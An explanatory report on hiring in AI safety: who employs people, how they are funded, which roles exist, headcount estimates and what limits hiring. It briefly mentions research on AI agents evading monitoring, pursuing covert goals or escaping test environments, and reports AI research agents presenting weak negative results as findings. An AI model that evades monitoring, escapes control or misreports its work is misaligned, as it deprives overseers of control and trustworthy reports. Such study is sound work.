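# Which roles AI labs and AI safety organisations hire for, and what limits their hiring

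## What are the employers, the jobs and the steps in hiring?

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Companies that build AI, small research organisations and governments all employ people to do this work. Many of the people they hire are not researchers but engineers, security staff, policy specialists, writers and people who run budgets and events. Many people apply, yet employers complain that they cannot find staff. Zurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), collected what employers and others had published about hiring in the field, and heard that many posts for generalists draw hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Zurek had known the field for four months at the time and calls this evidence anecdotal.

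### The employers and their money

Frontier labs, such as Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, are the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their money comes from investors and customers or, in Google DeepMind's case, from its parent company, Google. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* explains that a non-profit foundation controls the company. A lab's safety team, whose main job is to reduce harm from AI, seldom has to look for donors. It can also offer pay that few other employers can match. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. But the team does not set its own size, because its posts come out of a company budget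 that also has to staff model training, products and sales.

Independent safety organisations are funded by donations, investment or contracts. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, depends mainly on donations. It accepts no money from AI companies and no gifts from employees of frontier labs, though it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. This policy protects the impartiality of its assessments but excludes some of the people best able to give. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that fundraising limits its recruiting "to some degree", given what AI companies pay. According to its *Careers* page, METR now offers base salaries competitive with those of top labs. Base salary excludes company shares, however, which Anthropic offers in addition, according to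 *Shape how AI meets the world*.

Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend, moved from a non-profit structure to a public benefit corporation in January 2026 because it expected to have trouble meeting demand at scale as a non-profit. According to Apollo Research (2026), investors led by the fund 50Y are paying for a team that builds monitoring tools for AI coding agents, while philanthropy still covers part of the research and governance work. Investors' money lets an organisation hire before it has sales, and some of the jobs it pays for will support a product.

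Most non-profits in the field draw on a small circle of funders. Redwood Research, which does technical safety research, received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The grant was for general support, so Redwood could spend it on salaries. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its division for AI and biosecurity expects to give away around $1 billion in 2026. Zurek guesses that Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. Other funders also contribute. FAR.AI, another research non-profit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Despite these sums, an organisation whose work falls outside the main funder's priorities may receive little money.

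Taxpayers fund the government bodies, where rules constrain hiring as much as money does. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced models. DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years "to maintain current operations". That left little room for growth until October 2026, when HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

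British civil service posts normally go through fair and open competition, which is slow. The AI Security Institute obtained an exception, which the regulator, the Civil Service Commission, describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The institute may appoint a limited number of specialists without open competition, provided that it keeps to agreed types of role and agreed interviews, and the Commission monitors the results. The institute also tops up civil service pay with a "technical talent allowance", which makes up £68,525 of the £145,000 salary at the highest level in its *Expression of Interest* for cyber specialists.

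The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, has had less freedom in hiring. Transformer found recent advertisements with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, which are lightly taxed but set on rigid scales. Only EU citizens qualify. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total.

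### What people in these jobs do

A research scientist chooses research questions and answers them. In Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* role, for instance, that means working out how a trained model produces its behaviour. The scientist spends the week reading, forming a hypothesis, designing a test of it, and writing up or abandoning the result.

A research engineer builds and runs the software and experiments that the research needs. DeepMind's *Senior Research Engineer, Alignment* advertisement listed the typical daily work as developing prototypes, proposing algorithms, designing and scaling up experiments, overcoming technical obstacles and analysing results. Several of those tasks could also appear in a scientist's job description. Huyen's *Research scientist vs. research engineer* describes the conventional division, in which the scientist supplies original ideas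 and typically holds a PhD or has led papers at top conferences, while the engineer makes the experiments run. Huyen adds that some teams make no distinction.

In an earlier version of its careers page, *Join the team*, Anthropic explained why it gave researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff". In its view, large models had dissolved the boundary that used to separate research from engineering in machine learning. Engineers were authors on all its papers, often first authors, and Anthropic used the shared title to show them that they would have as much say over the company's direction as anyone else. The current version keeps the argument about engineers but no longer mentions the shared title, and Anthropic's *Join our team* listings from spring 2026 include both a "Senior Research Scientist" and a "Staff Research Engineer".

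One job title can also have more than one hiring route. Anthropic observed that its candidates tend to be either strong in engineering or strong in research, and it built different interviews for the two groups. It advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they will do better. METR merged its applications, putting everyone who had applied to be a research engineer, a research scientist or the lead of a research stream into the pool for its *Member of Technical Staff, Research* role.

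Security engineers protect an organisation's systems. At a lab, the most valuable thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model. The work includes auditing who has access to what, and attacking the organisation's own systems to find and fix weaknesses. Other people with a similar background measure how well AI models can hack. The AI Security Institute's cyber team builds simulated networks for models to attack. *Join us in understanding the path of AI* describes a job that combines both kinds of work at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the progress of AI. The engineer builds tests of hacking skill and secures the test environment to stop the AI from escaping.

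Policy and strategy specialists work on governance, meaning the rules, institutions and company policies that steer AI development. They read technical findings, work out what could go wrong, write memos and proposals, and meet the officials or managers who might act on them. *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes governance staff who model specific threats, such as loss of control over an AI system, and develop policy responses. A specialist inside a lab may write the company's safety rules or check that it complies with the law. A legal officer at the European AI Office investigates possible breaches of the AI Act.

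Communicators explain the work to outsiders. Some of these jobs have more to do with safety than others. Anthropic's spring 2026 listings had separate communications jobs for its research, its programming tool Claude Code and the Anthropic Institute. In December 2026, Epoch AI was looking for someone to make short videos about AI for TikTok and Instagram.

Operations managers keep the organisation running. Zurek's examples are managing contracts, answering the shared mailbox, paying salaries on time and coordinating recruitment. At the AI Office, the job also includes sorting messages from AI companies under supervision and following up on missed deadlines. These jobs vary a good deal with the organisation's size. Google DeepMind has specialists in programme management, travel, talent acquisition and public engagement, whereas Redwood Research recruits under only two headings, "Technical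 Staff" and "Generalist and Operations Staff". One generalist at an organisation like Redwood may do the work of several departments at a lab.

### From a need to a hire

Suppose a team at a non-profit tests whether AI agents can evade monitoring, and new models come out faster than its few members can test them. The team lead wants to hire another research engineer.

The lead first has to ask for headcount, the number of staff the organisation allows a team to have. Leadership weighs the request against those of other teams and against the money it can count on for several years, because a salary has to be paid for longer than most grants last. It may also ask who will supervise the new hire. A shortage of money or of managers' time can stop the process here, and outsiders will never know the team needed someone. Public bodies make these decisions more openly than private employers. For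 example, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would have about 40 contract posts in 2027, but made them subject to a budget not yet agreed and reserved the right to postpone or stop recruitment.

If leadership agrees to open the post, someone writes a job description that sets out who may apply. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026), for example, required at least three years' experience in software or machine learning. Citizenship can also affect eligibility. The AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but candidates for non-technical roles must meet civil service nationality rules (*Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*). A policy analyst from abroad may therefore be ineligible, even though the institute would sponsor a visa for a foreign programmer.

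Candidates then arrive through an advertisement, a colleague's referral or a direct approach. OpenAI employs "sourcers", who study which researchers are moving where, interest them in the company and guide them through the early interviews before recruiters take over. METR's *Technical Recruiter* post likewise involved seeking out AI researchers and engineers through various networks. Searching this way favours people who are already visible to the employer.

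Screening comes next, and it is limited by how much time reviewers have to read applications. OpenAI's *Interview guide* tells applicants to expect a reply in about a week. Epoch AI says in *Our Hiring Process* that it hides parts of each application from its reviewers where it can. The AI Security Institute may use AI tools to summarise applications and help rank them, but people make every decision.

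Those who pass go on to tests and interviews, which differ more between kinds of post than between kinds of employer.

| Employer and post | Tests | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| METR, usual elements | Code screen; paid take-home tests; paid trial in person, about two days | Technical and behavioural |
| Epoch AI, a technical post | Coding interview; paid take-home task of 5–10 hours with anonymous grading | Technical; about an hour with the manager |
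| AI Security Institute, technical | One or two, such as a take-home coding test | Two to four, one with leadership |
| AI Security Institute, non-technical | Sometimes a presentation or take-home task | Two to four, one with leadership |
| Anthropic, technical | Live coding | Experience and motivation |
| Anthropic, non-technical | None listed | Conversation about how the candidate thinks through problems |
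| European Commission, AI Office | Multiple-choice tests on a computer | Interview for the specific post |

A programmer without the usual credentials can show their skill by writing working code in front of the interviewer. Someone applying to run operations at Anthropic or the AI Security Institute has fewer chances to demonstrate their skill directly, so past experience and the impression they make in conversation probably count for more. Work tests also take up the time of existing staff, who must set the task, spend time with the candidate and mark the result. In a team of a few people, this work falls to staff who are already short of time.

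Employers can still lose a candidate after making an offer, because a lab may pay more or a visa may not come through. Anthropic used to warn that visas for operations roles were especially hard to support. Some posts at the AI Security Institute require security vetting, for which candidates usually need at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten or more for the highest level. Slow hiring can also lose candidates. According to the Civil Service Commission, the kind of specialists the institute wants are used to starting work about a week after they apply.

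### Work, openings and advertisements

The amount of work that needs doing, the number of job openings and the number of job advertisements can all differ, and only the advertisements are easy to count. For example, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the AI Office's safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 staff, far more than the Commission had proposed. This was a judgement about need and did not create any openings.

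An opening can also stay unfilled. The European Commission advertised for a lead scientific adviser to the AI Office at the end of 2024. The following May, Kroet reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* (2025) that the Commission had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody. The post was still vacant that autumn, after the rules the adviser was meant to work on had taken effect.

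Some advertisements are not for a current opening. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest* has a job description, a salary range and an application form, but it is for people who do not see a suitable role on the institute's list. Recruiters will contact them only if one arises. Epoch AI has a similar form and warns that it does not read the submissions regularly. METR has described its form as a roster of candidates it might contact "far into the future". The AI Office's call is similar, although a definite number of posts may follow. The Commission stores the forms in a database and searches it whenever a vacancy comes up.

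Counting advertisements can also understate hiring. METR's merged advertisement may cover several hires, and a job that goes to a referred candidate may never be advertised publicly. Job boards also select which roles to list. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose board many people in the field use, showed 12 roles on its *Google DeepMind* page in December 2025. It chose them from the lab's safety, governance, policy, ethics and security work, and referred readers to DeepMind's own site for other roles.

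## How many AI safety jobs are there, and how large a share of a lab's hiring are they?

Advertisements are a poor guide to the number of jobs, so we start with the people who hold them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) were working on AI safety in September 2025, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and similar matters. The estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

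McAleese estimated that the field's technical staff was growing by about 21% a year and its non-technical staff by 30%. If those rates held, the field would add about 130 technical and 150 non-technical jobs over the following year, not counting vacancies left by people who leave. Zurek heard of single generalist posts with hundreds of applicants, so this many new jobs would still leave most applicants without one.

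### A count of the whole field

McAleese searched for organisations using Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He then visited their websites and estimated how many people each employed. Many of the non-technical organisations also work on other subjects, so he guessed what fraction of their staff worked on AI safety. For the labs, he relied on published research agendas and papers, and included teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

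Some of his estimates are below. A dash means that he had no entry.

| Organisation | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 25 |
| European AI Office | – | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 |
| METR | 31 | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 20 |
| Apollo Research | 19 | – |
| Redwood Research | 10 | – |

On these figures, the UK institute had more safety staff than any lab. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had 85 of the 604 technical FTEs, or about one in seven. More than half of the active technical organisations had five people or fewer, and only five had 30 or more. At 21% annual growth, an organisation of five adds about one person a year.

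Readers of the post found errors in both directions. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, put the group's technical staff at about 18, where McAleese had 10. The same reader argued that McAleese had counted people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out academics who work on safety without using the label. The count also left out many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label. McAleese agreed that he was using the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. Another reader named three missing policy organisations, which McAleese said he had never come across.

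McAleese also counted some people who arguably do not belong. His table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose staff study a wide range of questions about AI, ethics and the humanities. Someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to the most serious risks, and McAleese offered to lower the number. The technical list includes 20 FTEs for MATS, which runs a research fellowship, but some of them presumably run the programme and do no research.

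The reader from Berkeley expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. That seems right for technical research, where 600 is probably too low because a search for safety organisations will miss university researchers who never use the term. The 500 figure is harder to judge because it depends on McAleese's guesses about what fraction of each organisation's work counts as AI safety, which could be too high or too low.

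The growth rates are weaker evidence than the totals. McAleese's tables give each organisation's starting year and a single estimate of its staff, so a growth curve drawn from them rises when a new organisation starts but doesn't show existing teams growing. The 21% may therefore reflect new organisations more than hiring. The 30% has a different problem, because McAleese found that a straight line fitted the non-technical data well. Linear growth adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage falls over time.

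Google Scholar profiles also suggest that the field has grown. McAleese found more than 300 researchers who list AI governance as an interest, up from 45 in 2022. His earlier model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, well below the 604 he found. The field may have grown faster than he expected, or his second count may have been more complete.

### Safety staff at the labs

The lab entries are probably the least reliable in the table. An outsider working from research agendas will miss people whose work the company does not publish, and McAleese accepted that he might be underestimating teams at companies that had grown quickly.

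A newer estimate is much higher. Olson (2026) argued in a March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that the labs' investment in safety roles looked negligible beside what they spent on making their systems more powerful. She called her estimate rough. The column is paywalled, but an unsigned summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, gives her figures as about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employed. The labs do not seem to have responded with their own figures.

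According to Mentat, OpenAI had roughly 200 of these people and xAI had two or three. If Olson's total includes both numbers, that leaves about 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. McAleese's figures were 80 for those two labs and 25 for OpenAI.

The eightfold difference between McAleese's and Olson's numbers for OpenAI probably comes from different definitions of safety work, since six months of hiring can hardly explain it. McAleese looked for teams that do safety research full-time, plus some governance staff. Olson's definition is unknown, and Mentat points out that "safety" can cover alignment research (trying to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its weaknesses), policy, and trust and safety (mostly stopping people from abusing a product). A lab with hundreds of millions of users needs a lot of people for trust and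 safety. McAleese's number is the better guide to how many people study how an AI system might escape human control, although it is probably too low. Olson's is closer to the number of people whose jobs involve safety in a broader sense.

Safety jobs at OpenAI are especially hard to count because its safety teams keep changing. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that, according to a former researcher, nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) had left. That may be one reason McAleese found only 15 technical FTEs there a year later. In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

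The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, in July. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI told journalists that the team still exists. After a merger like the one in July, people may continue the same safety work in a team with a general name. Counting safety staff by team name could therefore show a fall that did not happen or miss one that did.

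### Set against the size of the companies

Total staff numbers are easier to establish, at least for Anthropic. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). EconoTimes took these figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026, which US companies must submit before first selling shares to the public. EconoTimes gives no breakdown by type of work.

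Much of this growth came after early February 2026, when Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees (Olson, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, 2026). It added about 3,300 people over the next eight months, three times McAleese's count for the entire field of AI safety.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, with growth in every function, according to a Financial Times report cited by Evans (2026). Google DeepMind files no registration statement of its own, but subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 and Anthropic's 2,000 from Olson's total of 11,000 leaves about 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI combined. This estimate is very rough because Olson may have used different headcounts for each company.

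The 40 technical FTEs McAleese counted on Anthropic's safety teams would be less than 1% of the company's staff in September 2026. This understates their share, because his count was a year old by then and the teams have surely grown. But even if they had tripled in that year, they would have been only a little over 2% of the staff.

### What the labs advertise for

Job postings indicate what labs want next, rather than whom they have already hired. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) analysed the roles that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind listed in early March 2026. The largest category at Anthropic and OpenAI was go-to-market (sales, marketing and customer support), and its share had risen sharply within a year.

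| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market | 17% → 31% | 18% → 28% |
| Part of go-to-market: technical staff who help customers adopt AI | 5% → 11% | 11% → 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The technical jobs in the second row have titles such as "Solutions Architect" and "Forward Deployed Engineer". The people who hold them help clients find uses for AI and connect it to their systems. An engineer who sees hundreds of openings at a safety-minded lab may find that many are jobs like these.

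The study gives percentages, but OpenAI's 21 openings for designing its own chips made up 3% of its list, so the whole list had about 700 openings. Research, at 7%, would then be about 50 openings, and go-to-market about 200. Google DeepMind is not comparable, because Google's existing sales force sells its models and few sales jobs appear among the lab's own advertisements.

Two later snapshots suggest that OpenAI's list of open roles did not change much. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an unsigned analysis of job descriptions from May, classed 195 OpenAI roles, or 29%, as go-to-market. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which tracks company job boards, showed 749 open roles in August. Neither source is as careful as Denain and Hutcheson's study, and they may sort roles differently. Others can extend the comparison using Epoch AI's daily archive of Anthropic's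 and OpenAI's postings, which its *Leading AI companies* page showed as updated on 25 November 2026.

### Research openings and safety openings

Denain and Hutcheson did not report a separate share for safety, and their figure for research is a poor substitute because much of the research at a lab aims to make models more capable. OpenAI, for example, was looking for researchers to improve training in which models learn from simulators or by playing against themselves. Anthropic had several openings for people to build the simulated tasks on which models practise new skills. People in these jobs may care about safety and sometimes contribute to it, but the companies are not hiring them for that.

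Some safety jobs are outside research. Anthropic hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models before release, at salaries in the middle to upper $200,000s, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm involved to help attract the right candidates. Security engineers and policy specialists may also work on reducing harm from AI, but job boards often list their roles under security or policy.

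How much OpenAI appears to hire for safety depends heavily on whether trust and safety roles are counted. The May analysis found 58 of these roles at OpenAI, about 9% of the list. That is slightly more than the roughly 50 openings that Denain and Hutcheson's figures imply for all of OpenAI's research. Counting only research on the safety of future models would give some fraction of those 50, and the published figures do not show what fraction.

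Even a correctly classified advertisement may not be a new job. On 21 August 2026, FirstIn found that OpenAI's advertisement for a "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training" had been online for 3.2 years and the one for a "Researcher, Alignment" for two years. Both were among the ten oldest on the company's list. FirstIn says that such roles usually have a very high bar or poor pay, or that candidates keep turning them down. But a company that always wants good alignment researchers may instead leave one advertisement up permanently and hire from it many times.

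### Why a fast-growing lab may add few safety jobs

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.163 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported from the filing. This growth creates work in proportion to the number of customers, because every large client may want help with installation and every region needs people who know its market. In March, 52% of Anthropic's open sales roles were in the United States, 29% in Europe and 19% in the Asia-Pacific region.

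The amount of safety research a lab needs depends less on how many customers it has than on how many models it trains, how capable they are and how many questions about them remain open. These also increase, and faster releases mean more testing, but a lab does not have to hire a new safety researcher for every group of new customers. Once a team has tested whether a model can help someone build a weapon, the result holds for that model everywhere, and a better method of monitoring AI agents can protect a thousand customers as easily as a hundred. Trust and safety is an exception, since more users bring more abuse to deal with.

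A safety team can therefore grow while its share of the company shrinks. Suppose that OpenAI really had 200 safety staff among its 4,500 employees in March 2026, or 4.4%. If it added 50 more while growing to 8,000 employees over nine months, its safety staff would increase by a quarter, but their share would fall to about 3%. A critic like Olson, who is interested in a company's priorities, would see a decline, even though job-seekers would have 50 new jobs to apply for, far more than most independent organisations can offer.

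To keep the share at 4.4%, OpenAI would have to add about 155 safety staff in those nine months. The entire technical safety field, as McAleese counts it, would grow by only about 130 people in a year. Different definitions again explain part of the gap, since many of the 155 would not be researchers. But if the labs tried to expand their research teams as fast as their sales teams, they would soon be competing for the same few experienced people, many of whom already work for one of the labs or for a small non-profit.

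## What limits how many people a safety team can hire?

The scarcity of experienced people only partly explains why teams with money and plenty of work turn away hundreds of applicants. The fullest public account of their reasons comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS research fellowship. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed and what stopped them from hiring. They came from labs, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and funders.

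Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so readers cannot tell whether four interviewees or twenty mentioned a given problem. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. Most of the conversations were about technical research, and the findings on governance are based on fewer interviews. MATS also has a stake in one of the conclusions, that fellowships are an important route into a job.

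### Supervision

A new researcher needs someone to help choose a question, spot a flawed experiment and advise when to give up on an idea. According to MATS Research, a senior researcher can do this for only a few people before the quality of the work drops, even when there is money to hire more. If an organisation has two senior researchers who can each guide three juniors, it needs a third senior researcher before it can hire a seventh junior.

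Teams with too few senior staff to train juniors look for people who need little guidance, which usually means people with years of experience. This prolongs the shortage, because juniors who aren't trained don't become senior staff who can train others.

A shortage of experienced managers can also limit hiring at funders. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2026) said that people straight out of university had done well there as grantmakers. But the organisation can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says research managers, who look after researchers' plans and progress, are particularly hard to find. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, so training more of them might ease the shortage faster than waiting for juniors to become senior scientists.

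Some figures suggest that mentors are less scarce than the interviewees believed. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by one of the people who built MATS, applications to mentor at MATS were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications to be a fellow 1.8-fold. The number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At Google DeepMind, about ten members of the safety team supervised around 50 outside researchers in a year, on top of their own work.

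However, mentoring a fellow is a smaller commitment than managing an employee. A fellowship ends after a few months whether or not the project worked, but a manager remains responsible for a struggling employee. The field may have many willing mentors but too few people who can run a permanent team.

### Headcount

MATS Research found that some larger, well-established organisations clearly had the capacity to take on more people, but internal bureaucracy over headcount prevented them from growing. MATS does not name these organisations or say how many there were.

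In a company that sets staff numbers once a year, a team lead may meet an excellent candidate in March and have no post to offer until the next budget. The benefit of another safety researcher is also much harder to estimate in a budget request than the revenue from another salesperson, whose manager may be asking for the same money.

A limit on headcount probably hurts junior candidates most. A junior and an expert each take up one post, so a lead who is allowed one hire has good reason to choose the expert, even at twice the salary. If the limit were money instead, the organisation might prefer to hire two juniors for the same amount.

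Labs also often transfer their own engineers to jobs building safety methods into products, because those engineers already know the company's systems. The safety effort then grows without any openings for outsiders.

### The cost of a bad hire

When supervision is scarce, a hiring mistake wastes a lot of it. If a senior researcher can supervise three people and one of them still can't work independently after six months, a third of the researcher's supervision in that time has produced very little. The team may then spend months finding a replacement.

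Employers therefore want strong evidence before they make an offer. MATS Research found that they put the most trust in having worked with the candidate themselves, or in hearing from a colleague who had and whose standards they knew. Both counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications. Academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

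Relying on colleagues' recommendations is reasonable because the alternatives are weak. Zurek notes that even the best methods of assessing candidates are only moderately correlated with later job performance. But a recommendation also depends on whether the candidate has had a chance to work with someone the employer knows. Someone who has spent a summer at a well-connected organisation has a large advantage over an equally able person who hasn't.

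A reader of *New talent is coming to AI safety* blamed the employers, and argued that many of the people who run recruitment do it because somebody has to and have no agreed description of a good candidate. The reader thought they come to fear making a mistake, which slows hiring and favours people they already know. The reader cited no data, but the comment fits what MATS heard about references.

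The interviewees disagreed about how to get better evidence about candidates. Some found that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only for assessment, which would let them see four to five times as many people but produce less research. Short trials would help people who lack connections, if they can take a month away from their job.

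MATS proposes that mentors write a structured evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as independence, speed and "research taste" (the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing). This would make references easier to compare, but only for people who had already won a place on a fellowship.

### Growing too fast

In a February 2025 hiring post, Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, wrote that people were "by far" the team's biggest bottleneck and that none of its projects was short of compute, the computing power used to train and test models. Shah estimated in a footnote that, for any increase of less than 25%, a given percentage more people would have about ten times the impact of the same percentage more compute. This is the nearest thing to a measurement of how much another hire would add.

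On Shah's estimate, adding three people (10%) to a team of 30 would add about ten times as much as giving it 10% more compute. The value of extra compute may fall as a team gets more of it, so this does not mean that the three hires would be worth the same as doubling the team's compute. The estimate also leaves out cost, so it does not show whether extra money would be better spent on salaries or compute.

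Shah was trying to attract applicants at the time, so he had a reason to stress how much a new person would matter. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) still expected more people to speed up the team's work but did not repeat the estimate. The ratio may have changed since 2025, because researchers who run many AI agents at once need more compute.

Shah warned that when a team grows by more than 25%, the last person hired can do more harm than good. Newcomers take time from the people who know the work, and coordination gets harder. A team of 30 has 435 possible pairs of colleagues, while a team of 40 has 780. Most pairs never need to talk, but the number of possible misunderstandings still grows faster than the team.

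Shah's 25% figure was about one team and should not be applied to every organisation. A group of five would exceed it by making a second hire within a year. Small teams have grown much faster. Longview Philanthropy, a foundation, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled, according to Zurek, who guesses that growing any faster might have lowered the quality of their work.

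*AI safety undervalues founders*, written by a founder, argues that the field has been much too cautious. It says that funders held back young organisations, sometimes deliberately, while frontier AI companies were growing two- to threefold a year. It also argues that if growth brings in weaker people, selective programmes and grantmakers can filter them out later.

That answers the worry that the whole field will decline in quality, but not Shah's worry that a single team's experienced members will run out of time. The labs' overall growth is also a poor guide to how fast a safety team can grow, since much of it was in sales and customer support, where training a newcomer probably takes less of a senior researcher's time. A field can grow quickly without overloading any one team if people start new organisations, as a founder argued some years ago in *There should be more AI safety orgs*.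 But each new organisation needs a leader and someone to run its operations, and both are hard to find.

### Automation

The people MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years. AI agents were beginning to write entire software features by themselves, and senior engineers got far more out of them than juniors did. Senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and others later had to rewrite.

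MATS calls people who quickly run experiments on an established line of research "Iterators", and people who create new lines of research "Connectors". Employers mostly wanted Iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. According to a reply to a reader's question, MATS had not formally checked the forecasts in the previous edition, from May 2024, but they seemed right in direction.

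Evidence from Anthropic a year later supports the prediction about juniors. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hires. That share fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and juniors fell from 21% to 14% of all technical staff, according to figures from the full study quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The study used the company's own records and 17 interviews, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary. In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software managers said that using AI had led them to hire fewer people.

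The share of hires who are junior can fall while the number of junior hires stays the same. Anthropic roughly tripled in size over the year before the study. If its technical hiring also tripled, 27 juniors among 100 hires would have become 27 among 300, and a junior's chances would depend mainly on how many more people were applying.

AI may not be the only cause, either. A company that has become famous can attract more experienced applicants and may prefer them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing. Anthropic sells the agents in question and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But other companies show a similar pattern. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that start-ups built around AI did 15% less entry-level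 hiring than comparable firms.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also do the senior part of research. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each. They did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

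The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They tested ideas on small, artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When AI reviewers criticised a design, the agents added caveats and carried on. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

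Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work, but the weakness appears elsewhere. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that chose its own questions and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low, and the study concluded that such agents most needed to improve at finding questions that matter. Anthropic judged its Mythos 5.1 model "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" in AI research and development.

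By late 2026, agents could do much of the work that teams used to give to junior engineers, but teams still needed experienced people to choose a question and know when to drop it. This may not last long. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models were available by the end of the year.

Agents also make the shortage of supervision worse. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, the agents directed by Anthropic's staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Agents don't need a budgeted post, but a senior researcher who is checking the work of ten of them has less time to supervise a junior colleague.

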